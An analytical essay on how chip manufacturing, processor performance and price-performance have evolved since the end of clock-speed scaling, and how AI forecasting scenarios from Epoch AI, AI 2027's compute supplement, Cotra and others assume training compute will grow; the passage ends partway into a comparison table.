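Wafers are the discs of silicon on which manufacturers make chips, and larger ones spread the cost of each processing step over more chips. Moving from 200 to 300 millimetres gave 2.25 times the area, and the industry aimed to cut the cost per chip by more than 30 percent. The 2001 edition forecast a similar step to 450 millimetres around 2013, but called it doubtful that the usual way of growing silicon crystals would work at that size. In 2009 the committee moved its forecast for 450-millimetre production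 to between 2014 and 2016. The leading factories still use 300-millimetre wafers.

The roadmap was more accurate on some later changes in manufacturing method. Allan's slides give 2014 as the date for three-dimensional flash memory, which stacks storage cells in layers. IEEE also gives 2014 as the year flash makers moved to three dimensions.

### The expected end of shrinking

The final ITRS projected that transistors would stop shrinking around 2021. IEEE, which took over the work, also expected two-dimensional scaling to reach fundamental limits sometime after 2020. Its roadmap called for building upwards, first with transistors whose gate surrounds the channel and later with fully vertical ones. Flash memory makers had already increased the number of bits per chip this way, so density could keep growing even after transistors stop shrinking.

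The wiring figures alone do not support the same 2020 summary's claim that Moore's law "continues unabated". A fall in half-pitch from 45 to 18 nanometres over ten years raises density by a factor of about 6, whereas doubling every two years would raise it by a factor of 32. The remaining factor of 5 would have to come from tighter layouts and larger chips. Zhang's estimate that density now takes more than three years to double suggests that tighter layouts have not supplied all of it.

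Gains are also no longer uniform across a chip. Processors keep data nearby in SRAM, memory that uses six transistors per bit, and SRAM cells have nearly stopped shrinking. They were vulnerable because almost all their projected improvement in the 2001 edition's model came from finer wiring and very little from better design.

The effect on a whole chip depends on how much of it is memory. Suppose SRAM takes up half the area and stays the same size at the next node, while the logic shrinks to half its area. The same design needs 75 percent of its former area, so density rises by a third instead of doubling. If SRAM fills only a fifth of the chip, density rises by two thirds. Readers can miss this difference if they see only a single figure for transistor density, especially when a manufacturer quotes it for logic alone.

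### What the steady curve cost

In 2001 the ITRS acknowledged that most people in the industry found it hard to imagine affording another 15 years of rising equipment and factory costs. The industry did afford them, but the density curve doesn't show the financial strain, the money companies lost on 157-nanometre lithography, or the two decades of work on EUV before a factory could use it at scale.

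By 2019, semiconductor companies were spending 14.6 percent of their revenue on research and development, according to IEEE. Production also became more expensive, since each layer that needed double patterning took two exposures instead of one. IEEE expected EUV to cut the number of masks drastically. Larger wafers, which were supposed to help cover these costs, did not arrive.

The density forecasts therefore depended on an assumption about money as well as physics. The roadmaps set targets but did not forecast how much research reaching them would take. Extending the curve today also means assuming that companies will keep increasing their spending to maintain the trend.

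## How computing performance grew after the break

Clock speeds stalled after 2004, so chip makers had to find other ways to turn extra transistors into performance. How well they did depends on the measure. The performance of a single processor core now improves by only a few percent a year, while the operations per second that a dollar buys in AI chips have recently grown by about half each year.

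Both can be true because performance per dollar is a product of several factors:

$$\frac{\text{operations per second}}{\text{dollar}} = \frac{\text{clock frequency} \times \text{operations per cycle per core} \times \text{cores per chip}}{\text{price per chip}}$$

Computing performance is the product of clock frequency and other factors. After frequency stalls, performance keeps growing at its old pace only if the other factors grow faster. If frequency used to contribute a factor of 1.4 per generation, the others now have to supply an extra factor of 1.4.

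Today's AI chips show how far this substitution has gone. Nvidia, the American company that sells most of them, released the Blackwell Ultra in 2025. Epoch AI lists its peak speed as 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its clock runs at roughly 2 GHz, about half the speed of a 2004 desktop processor, so it completes more than a million operations per cycle.

### Several cores and Amdahl's law

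Processor makers began by putting two or more cores on a chip and running each a little slower. The AMD server chip of 2006 drew about 95 watts at 2.6 GHz and 55 watts at 1.8 GHz. Two copies at the lower setting would draw 110 watts and together complete 3.6 billion cycles per second, which is 38 percent more cycles than one copy at 2.6 GHz for 16 percent more power. Running one copy at 3.6 GHz would have needed a higher voltage and far more power.

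Simpler cores help too. A core's performance grows with the square root of its area, according to a rule of thumb called Pollack's rule. A core with half the area therefore has 71 percent of the performance, and two of them together have 141 percent.

These gains reach the user only if the software can use all the cores. Hennessy (2020), a computer scientist who wrote the field's standard textbook with David Patterson, notes in his slides that multicore chips made programmers responsible for finding work that could run in parallel. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a fraction *f* of a program can run in parallel on *N* cores, the speedup is

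$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/N}$$

If 90 percent of a program can run in parallel, four cores make it 3.1 times faster, 16 cores 6.4 times and 64 cores 8.8 times. No number of cores can make it more than ten times faster, because the serial tenth still takes as long as before. Even a program that is 99 percent parallel runs only about 39 times faster on 64 cores.

### Graphics processors and specialised chips

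A graphics processor (GPU) has to colour millions of pixels, mostly independently of one another, so its designers fill the chip with simple arithmetic units and leave out much of the circuitry that helps a conventional processor (CPU) run a single program quickly. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 4,000 chips released since 2000 and found that GPUs were generally about ten times faster than CPUs at 32-bit arithmetic. A single GPU from 2019 could have made the 2008 list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers.

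GPU clocks also kept rising after CPU clocks stalled. They tripled from about 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz, and Sun and colleagues consider this the largest single cause of GPU improvement. GPU clocks had started far below the speeds at which power became a problem for CPUs, so they had room to rise and reached the clock-speed break later.

Designers can gain more by building circuits for one operation. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, had separate units for multiplying matrices. Its ordinary circuits could perform 3.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> 16-bit operations per second, and its matrix units could perform 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup>, about four times as many. *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of such designs, argues that specialised chips made on an old 12-nanometre process can outperform 7- and 5-nanometre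 technology on deep-learning tasks.

However, designers can remove general-purpose overhead only once. After that, further gains depend on better manufacturing, larger chips or more power, as they do for any other chip. Specialised chips are also of little use for work that does not fit their circuits.

### Lower-precision arithmetic

Computers traditionally stored decimals in 32 or 64 bits. Using fewer bits makes rounding coarser but greatly reduces the circuitry needed for arithmetic. A multiplier works rather like long multiplication on paper, so halving the number of digits cuts its circuitry to about a quarter. It also halves the data to store and move. Neural networks tolerate coarse rounding because each result combines many numbers whose small errors partly cancel. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate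 that specialisation, including hardware support for lower-precision formats, had raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten beyond the underlying trend.

Lower-precision arithmetic makes it hard to measure how much faster chips have become, because a 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one. One solution is to multiply the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so that a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision shows no improvement. Epoch AI uses this measure, called bit-operations, for its current price-performance series. In that series, Nvidia's GB300, a version of Blackwell Ultra for rack-sized systems, has roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation.

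Counting the same two chips in different ways gives very different answers. The per-watt column uses Nvidia's power ratings, 300 watts for the P100 and 1,400 for the GB300:

| What one counts | GB300 ÷ P100 | Per dollar | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations on ordinary circuits | 7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 16-bit operations, with matrix units where available | 120 | 22 | 25 |
| Bit-operations | 200 | 37 | 43 |
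| Operations at the narrowest format (16 bits, then 4) | 800 | 150 | 170 |

The last row includes all of the newer chip's gains from lower precision, and the second row includes none of them. The first row applies to users who need ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Over nine years, their performance per dollar rose by about 30 percent. Nvidia could have given these users a larger gain, but it chose to use the chip's area for matrix units.

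Measuring performance in bit-operations does not entirely remove the effect of precision. Epoch's figures show the GB300 delivering about a third more performance per dollar than its predecessor, the GB200, because Nvidia sped up 4-bit arithmetic by about half. Peak speed for developers who train in 16 bits did not change.

Performance growth from narrower number formats will run out. Going from 16 bits to 4 is two halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Developers may find long before then that they still need wider formats for parts of training.

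### Larger and stacked chips

Designers can add transistors by making the chip bigger. Sun and colleagues found that the largest GPUs grew over time, and concluded that smaller transistors alone would not have kept up with Moore's law. But larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. If defects occurred at random, averaging one per 10 square centimetres, about 67 percent of chips measuring 4 square centimetres would work, but only 45 percent of those measuring 8. Each working copy of the larger chip would cost three times as much, for twice the area.

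To avoid this, manufacturers can test smaller pieces, called chiplets, separately and join the good ones in one package. CPU makers were already doing this in 2019, and Sun and colleagues called it a natural solution for GPUs. Nvidia did the same with Blackwell, which joins two pieces of silicon, each close to the largest size a lithography machine can print at once. Trade coverage such as Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam* describes chiplets and advanced packaging as options that now compete with moving to the next node.

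AI chips also carry stacks of memory, which shortens the path data travels. Stacking processors is harder because heat from the lower layers has to pass through the upper ones. Neither method makes a transistor cheaper or more efficient, so a package with twice the silicon costs more to make and, at the same clock and voltage, draws about twice the power.

### More power per chip

The power rating of a flagship GPU rose from about 150 watts in the early 2000s to 300 watts around 2010, then stayed there for most of the decade. Sun and colleagues thought in 2019 that it was approaching the limit of the air and water cooling then in use. It has since more than quadrupled. The table sets Nvidia's power ratings against the peak 16-bit speeds in Epoch's data:

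| Chip | Year | Power rating (watts) | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 300 | 21 | 0.07 |
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 120 | 0.4 |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 310 | 0.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 990 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 2.2 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 1,400 | 2,500 | 1.8 |

From the P100 to the V100, speed rose almost sixfold at the same power, mainly because of the new matrix units. From the V100 to the GB300, speed rose 21-fold, while power rose by a factor of 4.7 and operations per watt by a factor of 4.5. Higher power therefore accounted for about half of that gain, measured in doublings. Its share has been larger since the H100. Power doubled while 16-bit speed rose by a factor of 2.5, so operations per watt rose only about a quarter in three years.

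The fall in the last row is partly due to the choice of measure, because the GB300's extra power mainly supports faster 4-bit arithmetic. The power figures are also maximum ratings, and a chip may draw less when it runs 16-bit work.

Buyers accept higher power use because electricity is cheap compared with the chip. An H100 running at full power all year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs roughly $500 before cooling, whereas Epoch estimates the chip's 2025 price at $26,000. The cost of power will not stop the trend soon, but the difficulty of removing heat and supplying whole buildings with electricity may.

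### Growth before and after, measure by measure

Since the break, growth has slowed on some measures but not on others. The table gives annual rates:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of a single core | over 50% | down to 2–3% |
| Desktop processors on standard tests | 60% (1990–2000), 41% (2000–2004) | 29% (2004–2013) |
| Operations per second per AI chip, 16-bit | – | 36% |
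| Operations per watt | 67% (calculated from Dennard's rule) | 40% (leading AI chips) |
| Operations per second per dollar | 35% (long-run figure for CPUs) | 49% (AI chips, 2023–2025) |

The single-core rates come from accounts by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, based on Hennessy and Patterson's work. Without being rewritten, a program runs 58 times faster after a decade of 50 percent annual growth, but only 1.3 times faster after a decade at 3 percent. Growth slowed because designers lost the gains from clock frequency and had also used up most of their known methods for making one core do more per cycle.

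The desktop figures come from *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017). The tests behind the 29 percent figure run copies of the same task in parallel, so their scores include the full benefit of multiple cores. That figure is the most that multicore chips could offer, and it is still less than half the growth rate of the 1990s.

Published growth rates for AI chip performance vary with the choice of hardware. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 43 percent a year for 16-bit performance per chip, while Epoch's more recent series gives 36 percent. Over ten years, performance would grow 36-fold at the Stanford rate and 22-fold at the Epoch rate.

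Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports slower growth than the 67 percent a year implied by Dennard's rule with a new node every two years. The 40 percent figure includes the one-off benefit of matrix units. At fixed precision, efficiency has improved at roughly half that rate. Between the V100 and the GB300, which both have matrix units, efficiency at 16 bits grew about 20 percent a year. Sun and colleagues found that GPU operations per watt doubled every three to four years, or 19 to 26 percent a year, before AI chips came to dominate the market.

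Price-performance has held up best, though the latest estimate uses only three years of data. Epoch divides the bit-operations of all major AI chips sold in each quarter by what their owners paid, and finds that this ratio grew 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It grew at 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then at about 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

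Performance per dollar also depends on who is buying. On Epoch's measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large margin. If competition reduced that margin, performance per dollar would improve even if the hardware stayed the same. All these figures use peak speeds, which real workloads rarely reach.

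Older data shows slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* found price-performance doubling every 2.95 years (26 percent a year) for top GPUs and every 2.3 years (35 percent a year) at 16 bits. The 35 percent rate almost exactly matches the long-run figure for CPUs.

### The dispute over processor prices

Economists disagree about whether improvement in the price-performance of ordinary processors slowed. According to the official US producer price index, it almost stopped. Byrne and colleagues argue that the index became inaccurate because Intel changed how it set list prices. The index tracks the price of each model over time. In 2000 and 2001, Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor within a year of launch, but by 2010–2012 it did so for only about 20 percent of them. Progress then came from new models that offered more performance for the same price, which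 the index largely missed.

Byrne and colleagues instead estimated statistically how price varied with performance on standard tests, then tracked the price of constant performance. They also ran a version with technical features such as clock speed in place of test scores:

| Average annual price change | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for test scores | −42% | −46% | −42% |
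| Adjusted for technical features | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |

Until 2004, the choice of measure made little difference because clock speed and performance rose together. After the break, an index based largely on clock speed showed almost no improvement in processor quality, even though performance kept rising.

Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, concludes that the steady 42 percent is most likely a statistical artefact. He argues that features such as clock speed affect what a chip costs to make, so leaving them out of a model gives misleading results. His own index for Intel processors shows a marked slowdown in price declines, as do prices for memory and for chips from contract manufacturers. Byrne and colleagues, quoted in Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope for better economic times ahead*, acknowledge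 the related puzzle of why computers did not keep getting cheaper as quickly if their processors did.

A simpler calculation from the same data, dividing performance by average list price, avoids part of the dispute. Average list prices of new Intel desktop processors fell 11 percent a year between 2000 and 2013, while performance grew 41 percent a year until 2004 and 29 percent a year afterwards. Growth in performance per dollar therefore slowed from about 58 percent a year to about 45 percent.

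The gap between this result and the steadier index comes largely from how the index weights speed. From 2004 on, a processor that was 10 percent faster typically sold for over 20 percent more, compared with about 10 percent more in 2000–2003. The index therefore gave each percent of extra performance more weight in the later period, which made up for slower performance growth. The simpler ratio is better for forecasting the supply of computation.

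### The dark-silicon forecast

In 2011 it seemed to some researchers that power limits would soon stall progress in multicore chips, as they had with clock speed. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) argued that if transistors kept shrinking while the power per transistor fell too slowly, a chip would hold more circuits than it could power at once. "Dark silicon" is the part that has to stay unpowered.

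The forecast combined three models. The device model projected transistor speed and power down to 8 nanometres, once with the 2010 ITRS figures and once with more conservative ones. The core model used measurements of real processors to estimate the smallest area and power needed for each level of performance. The multicore model then added cores until the chip ran out of area or power, or until doubling the number of cores improved performance by less than 10 percent. Together, the cores had a fixed limit of 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, the same as in a four-core Intel chip from 2008.

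With the ITRS figures, 21 percent of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. Average performance on 12 parallel programs would rise 7.9 times by 2024, compared with 32 times if it doubled each generation. With the conservative figures, it would rise only 3.7 times.

Power was only part of the reason. In the model, area also counts as dark if the software cannot use it. Eight of the 12 programs gained no more than tenfold even with practically unlimited power, because too little of their work could run in parallel. For a graphics task, the best modelled design had 4,864 cores and left only 8 percent of the chip dark.

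Other researchers shared their pessimism. Hardavellas (2012) expected an era of dark silicon "short of a technological miracle". *Power challenges may end the multicore era*, a later paper that used similar modelling, again estimated that up to 50 percent of a chip would be dark within three generations. A Cadence article projected 80 percent at 5 nanometres for a chip that kept its 28-nanometre power budget.

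The dark share itself is difficult to check, since designers can also run circuits slowly or fill the area with memory that seldom switches. The forecast's other parts have mixed results:

- **Transistor speed.** The ITRS version had a 3.06 GHz core reaching 11.8 GHz at 8 nanometres. The conservative version raised it by only a third, to about 4.1 GHz, which is close to what happened.
- **Ordinary software.** The forecast of modest gains fits the slow growth in single-core performance, though nobody can score it properly without running the same 12 programs on later chips.
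- **Power budget.** Buyers accepted far more than 125 watts, especially for AI chips.
- **Consequences for the industry.** The paper warned that extra transistors might stop being worth their cost in as few as three to five years, at which point Moore's law might end. Manufacturers were still moving to smaller nodes a decade later.

The last forecast failed mainly because companies redesigned their chips. The study left out specialised circuits, although its validation section lists them as a source of GPU speed. Its conclusion called for radically different architectures but doubted that anyone could develop them in time. Within about six years, Google was using chips with matrix units in its data centres and Nvidia was selling them. The work that drove demand for those chips was also more like the graphics task than the 12 general programs.

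Some dark silicon did appear, but in a useful form. Sun and colleagues say that techniques such as lowering the voltage and switching off the clock in idle circuits have helped GPUs stay within their power limits. Because a chip can carry separate circuits for several kinds of work and power only those it needs, specialisation is a good use for transistors that cannot all run at once.

The pessimists therefore made roughly the opposite mistake to the roadmap's clock-speed forecasters, who assumed that engineers would solve a power problem for which they had no solution. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues recognised the power problem but held the chip's purpose almost constant. Both groups treated a result that followed from their assumptions as a guide to the whole industry.

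### Which software gained

Before 2004, nearly all software ran faster on a new computer. Afterwards, the gains depended on whether the work could run in parallel. Programs in which each step needs the result of the previous one improved only as fast as a single core. Rewriting software was expensive, and for some problems nobody knew a parallel method. Byrne and colleagues cite research by Neil Thompson showing that firms that could exploit multicore chips had larger productivity gains than firms that could not.

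Neural-network training happened to suit the new hardware. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices produces a million results, and a chip can calculate each one independently. So little of the work is serial that very large speedups are possible under Amdahl's law. Training also works at low precision and repeats a few simple operations so many times that it is worth building circuits for them. Over nine years, performance per chip rose about 120-fold for developers who could use 16-bit matrix units, while a serial program, improving at 3 percent a year, became about 30 percent faster.

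## Compute assumptions in AI scenarios, factor by factor

The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The computation a dollar buys in AI chips has grown only about 50% a year. Developers made up most of the difference by spending more, so extending the fivefold rate requires assumptions about budgets as well as chips.

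### Spending, price-performance and utilisation

Training compute is the product of three factors:

$$C = S \times P \times U$$

*C* is the number of operations in the training run and *S* is the money spent on it. *P* is the number of operations a dollar buys if the chips always run at peak speed. *U* is utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieves.

An Nvidia H100 costs $26,000 and performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Over four years in service, it could perform at most 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> per dollar. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement on computing power to the scenario AI 2027, assumes 40 percent utilisation, which reduces this to 1.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> per dollar. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Epoch AI. At the reduced rate, it would have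 used up about $260 million worth of chips, excluding the cost of electricity, networking and staff. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4.

Because the factors multiply, so do their growth rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, largest language models | 5 times (90% interval 4 to 6) | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
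| Cost of a training run | 3.5 times | recent | Epoch AI |
| Cost of a training run, older estimate | 2.4 times (2.0 to 2.9) | since 2016 | Cottier and colleagues |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times (1.36 to 1.66) | since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar, longer run | 1.35 times (1.25 to 1.47) | – | Epoch AI |
| Length of a training run | 1.4 times (1.3 to 1.5) | since 2020 | Epoch AI |

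Multiplying the 3.5-fold growth in spending by the 1.49-fold growth in price-performance gives 5.2, and using 1.35 instead gives 4.7. Both are well within the interval for total growth, so on these figures utilisation explains little of it. On a logarithmic scale, better price-performance accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the growth, and spending for nearly all the rest.

The spending factor is also the least settled. The cost of a training run rises 33-fold in four years if it grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, and 150-fold if it grows by a factor of 3.5.

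Utilisation cannot contribute much to future compute growth because it cannot exceed 100 percent. Going from 40 to 100 percent would multiply training compute by 2.5, a one-time gain equal to about seven months of growth at the current rate. Utilisation does add uncertainty to any single compute estimate, however. Dean uses 40 percent in one place and 30 percent in another, and the higher figure gives a third more computation from the same chips.

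### Where training time enters

A run's computation also equals the number of chips, times their speed, times the length of the run, times utilisation. Training time is already part of *S* in the first formula, since a developer who keeps the same chips busy for twice as long pays for twice as many chip-hours. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 and then by 1.4 for longer runs would count the time twice and give growth of 7.3 times a year.

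Runs cannot keep getting longer. Suppose a run has to finish by a certain date. The developer can start early, with older chips and methods, or start late with better ones. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *T* achieves effective computation proportional to

$$T e^{-gT}$$

This is largest when *T* is 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware by a factor of 1.35, so *g* is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is less strict than the formula suggests, because developers can add new chips during a run.

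Once runs stop getting longer, a developer who wants fivefold growth has to enlarge the cluster fivefold each year instead of 3.6-fold. The cost might be the same, but the chips and the power to run them have to be available all at once. Epoch attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. In the later trend, runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for only about a fifth of fivefold growth on a logarithmic scale, so this trend depends less on training time than the one since 2018.

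### Where chip supply enters

Chip supply limits how much compute money can buy. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. It also estimates that the capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but that this growth has slowed to a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. It found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, growth in total capacity will gradually fall towards that rate.

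A cluster that grows 3.6-fold a year barely outpaces a world total that grows 3.3-fold, but one that grows fivefold while the total grows 2.5-fold doubles its share every year. At that rate, a training run that occupied 5 percent of the world's AI chips would need all of them in a little over four years.

For a while, leading companies can increase their computing power faster than the world supply grows because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold in each of the previous two years, while the world total tripled in 2025. If two companies with a combined 20 percent kept quadrupling while the total kept tripling,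 they would hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five.

From then on, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. If that supply had to grow fourfold a year while price-performance improved 1.49-fold, investment would have to rise 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, a level the article gives as possible, investment would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of today's gross world product. The article concludes that the scaling of compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

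Epoch's more optimistic dashboard describes current trends as appearing set to continue through 2030. Both statements can be true if leading companies' shares last until about then, but someone who reads only the dashboard would miss that condition.

### Straight lines and built-in slowdowns

Some authors extrapolate past trends. Epoch AI recommends compute growth of 4 to 5 times a year as a baseline, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates the growth of the machines and projects that the leading system in 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips.

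*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch, examined whether anyone could build such a machine, given limits on power, chip manufacturing, training data and the speed of moving data between chips. It found that training runs of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chips as the tightest limits. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, it would reach 1.6 × 10<sup>30</sup> operations by mid-2030, eight times the study's figure. Growth of 3.3 times a year would be enough to reach the study's figure by then.

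Dean instead builds the total from its parts, and forecasts that the computing power of the world's AI chips will grow 2.25 times a year until the end of 2027. This is the product of a 1.35-times yearly improvement in the chips, which is Epoch's historical trend, and a 1.65-times yearly increase in the number made. The leading company's share also grows 1.5 times a year, so its computing power grows 3.4 times a year. Because price-performance improves only about 1.4 times a year, the company's spending has to grow 2.4 times a year.

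The figure of 1.65 comes from two production steps after the chip itself: advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Dean expects makers of each to double their capacity every year but to lose a factor of about 1.2 because the products are getting harder to make. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory turned out to be the bottlenecks in 2025, ahead of processor chips.

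Processor wafers were plentiful because AI used so little of the factories' output. Dean estimates that AI's share of the most relevant production lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was 3 percent or less in 2023, and expects it to be no more than about 40 percent by 2027. After that, wafers become scarce and growth in chip production falls to about 1.25 times a year. The compute forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario known for its rapid timeline, includes this sharp slowdown, but only after most of the scenario's events.

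Enough time has passed to check some of Dean's figures against Epoch's estimates of May 2026. Both count chips in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same total speed:

| Quantity | Dean's forecast, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million in operation |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI, from press reports) |
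| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion (OpenAI's plan) |

This is a good start, but Dean made the forecast in April 2025 and could already draw on most of the year's orders. Dean's predictions about training runs are harder to check. Dean predicted that the leading company would finish a run of 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in February 2026, eight times the size of Grok 4's, but companies disclose so little that outsiders might not be able to confirm a run of that size.

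Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends Dean's projections. It expects growth in AI compute to slow from 3.4 times a year to 2.2 and then to 1.25 by 2031, with EUV lithography machines as the constraint. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* also expects growth to weaken. By its figures, GPT-4's developers used about 24,000 chips in 2022, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 in 2026. The number of chips thus grew about 2.1 times a year. The speed of each chip grew about 1.7 times a year, so total compute grew 3.55 times a year. Part of the 1.7 also comes from quantity, since each of the newer chips contains two large pieces of silicon.

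Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, for the funder Open Philanthropy, put explicit caps on growth. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI system, then projected when somebody could afford it. In her central case, computation per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or grew 1.32 times a year, and levelled off later in the century. She assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it hit 1 percent of the largest economy's output. Computation per dollar has since grown at close to the rate she projected. Her spending growth, 1.41 times a year, was far slower than either estimate in the table of growth rates.

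An author can also present several paths. Epoch AI's projection of how many large models developers will train by 2030 has a median, a conservative and an aggressive case, with different assumptions about investment in the largest training run and the number of models. Comparing the cases shows how the projection depends on spending, which a single path would hide.

### How much better can the chips get?

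Epoch's *Predicting GPU Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates the physical limits of GPUs using a model fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. In the model, transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all the progress in performance. The paper assumes that transistors cannot shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom, and projects that progress will stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> 32-bit operations per second.

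Nvidia's GB300 already performs about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second on its ordinary circuits, which is close to the lower end of that range. But its matrix units perform 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is above the whole range. The limit applies to a kind of arithmetic that AI developers now use much less, but it still helps show what happens once designers have finished moving chip area to matrix units.

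Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, worked from physics instead, calculating the minimum energy lost in switching transistors, charging wires and leakage. They estimated that chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those of the time. Chips would reach that limit in about 16 years if efficiency grew at the 40 percent a year that Epoch has measured for leading AI chips, or in 29 years at 20 percent, which is nearer the rate at fixed precision. On this estimate, efficiency could keep growing throughout the period that most AI scenarios cover before reaching physical limits, though designers could run out of affordable methods much earlier.

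*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) draws the most pessimistic conclusion from hardware. It estimates a 0.4 percent chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. It reaches this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten or so necessary steps, each conditional on the ones before. Sanders, who was then working at OpenAI, wrote a doctorate on ways around the limit of 60 millivolts per tenfold change in leakage.

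"Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely" includes two steps that concern hardware. It gives a 16 percent chance that running an AGI that does the work of one person will cost less than $25 an hour, and a 46 percent chance that industry will build enough chips and power plants. The 16 percent estimate assumes that hardware will improve by at most about a hundredfold in 15 years, because energy efficiency is close to known physical limits and nothing is ready to replace the transistor.

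A hundredfold improvement in 15 years is 1.36 times a year, so the ceiling in the most pessimistic of these works is the rate Dean uses in one of the fastest scenarios. Dean needs that rate to last for three years, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that it can last for 15, but their conclusions differ mostly because of other factors.

Much of it comes from how much computation they think the AI will need. They estimate that today's hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain. A hundredfold improvement would leave three, so the AI would have to get by on a thousandth of the brain's computation. They put 80 percent probability on its needs being within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of needing a thousandth or less is 17 percent, almost exactly their figure.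 Changing only the rate of hardware progress gives:

| Hardware progress over 15 years | Total gain | Chance that running costs fall far enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 4 times | 8% |
| 36% a year (their ceiling) | 100 times | 17% |
| 49% a year (Epoch's recent estimate) | 400 times | 22% |

This is a reconstruction of their reasoning, not their own calculation. Even if both hardware steps were certain, their other estimates would multiply to about 5 percent, which suggests that a different view of hardware alone should not change the answer by more than a factor of about three. Their compute assumption is also about the price of running AI, while the other works are mostly about training it.

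The works compare as follows:

| Work | Compute assumption | Shape | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 report | Price-performance 1.32 times a year, spending 1.41 times from 2025 | Capped | Share of the economy, limits of hardware |
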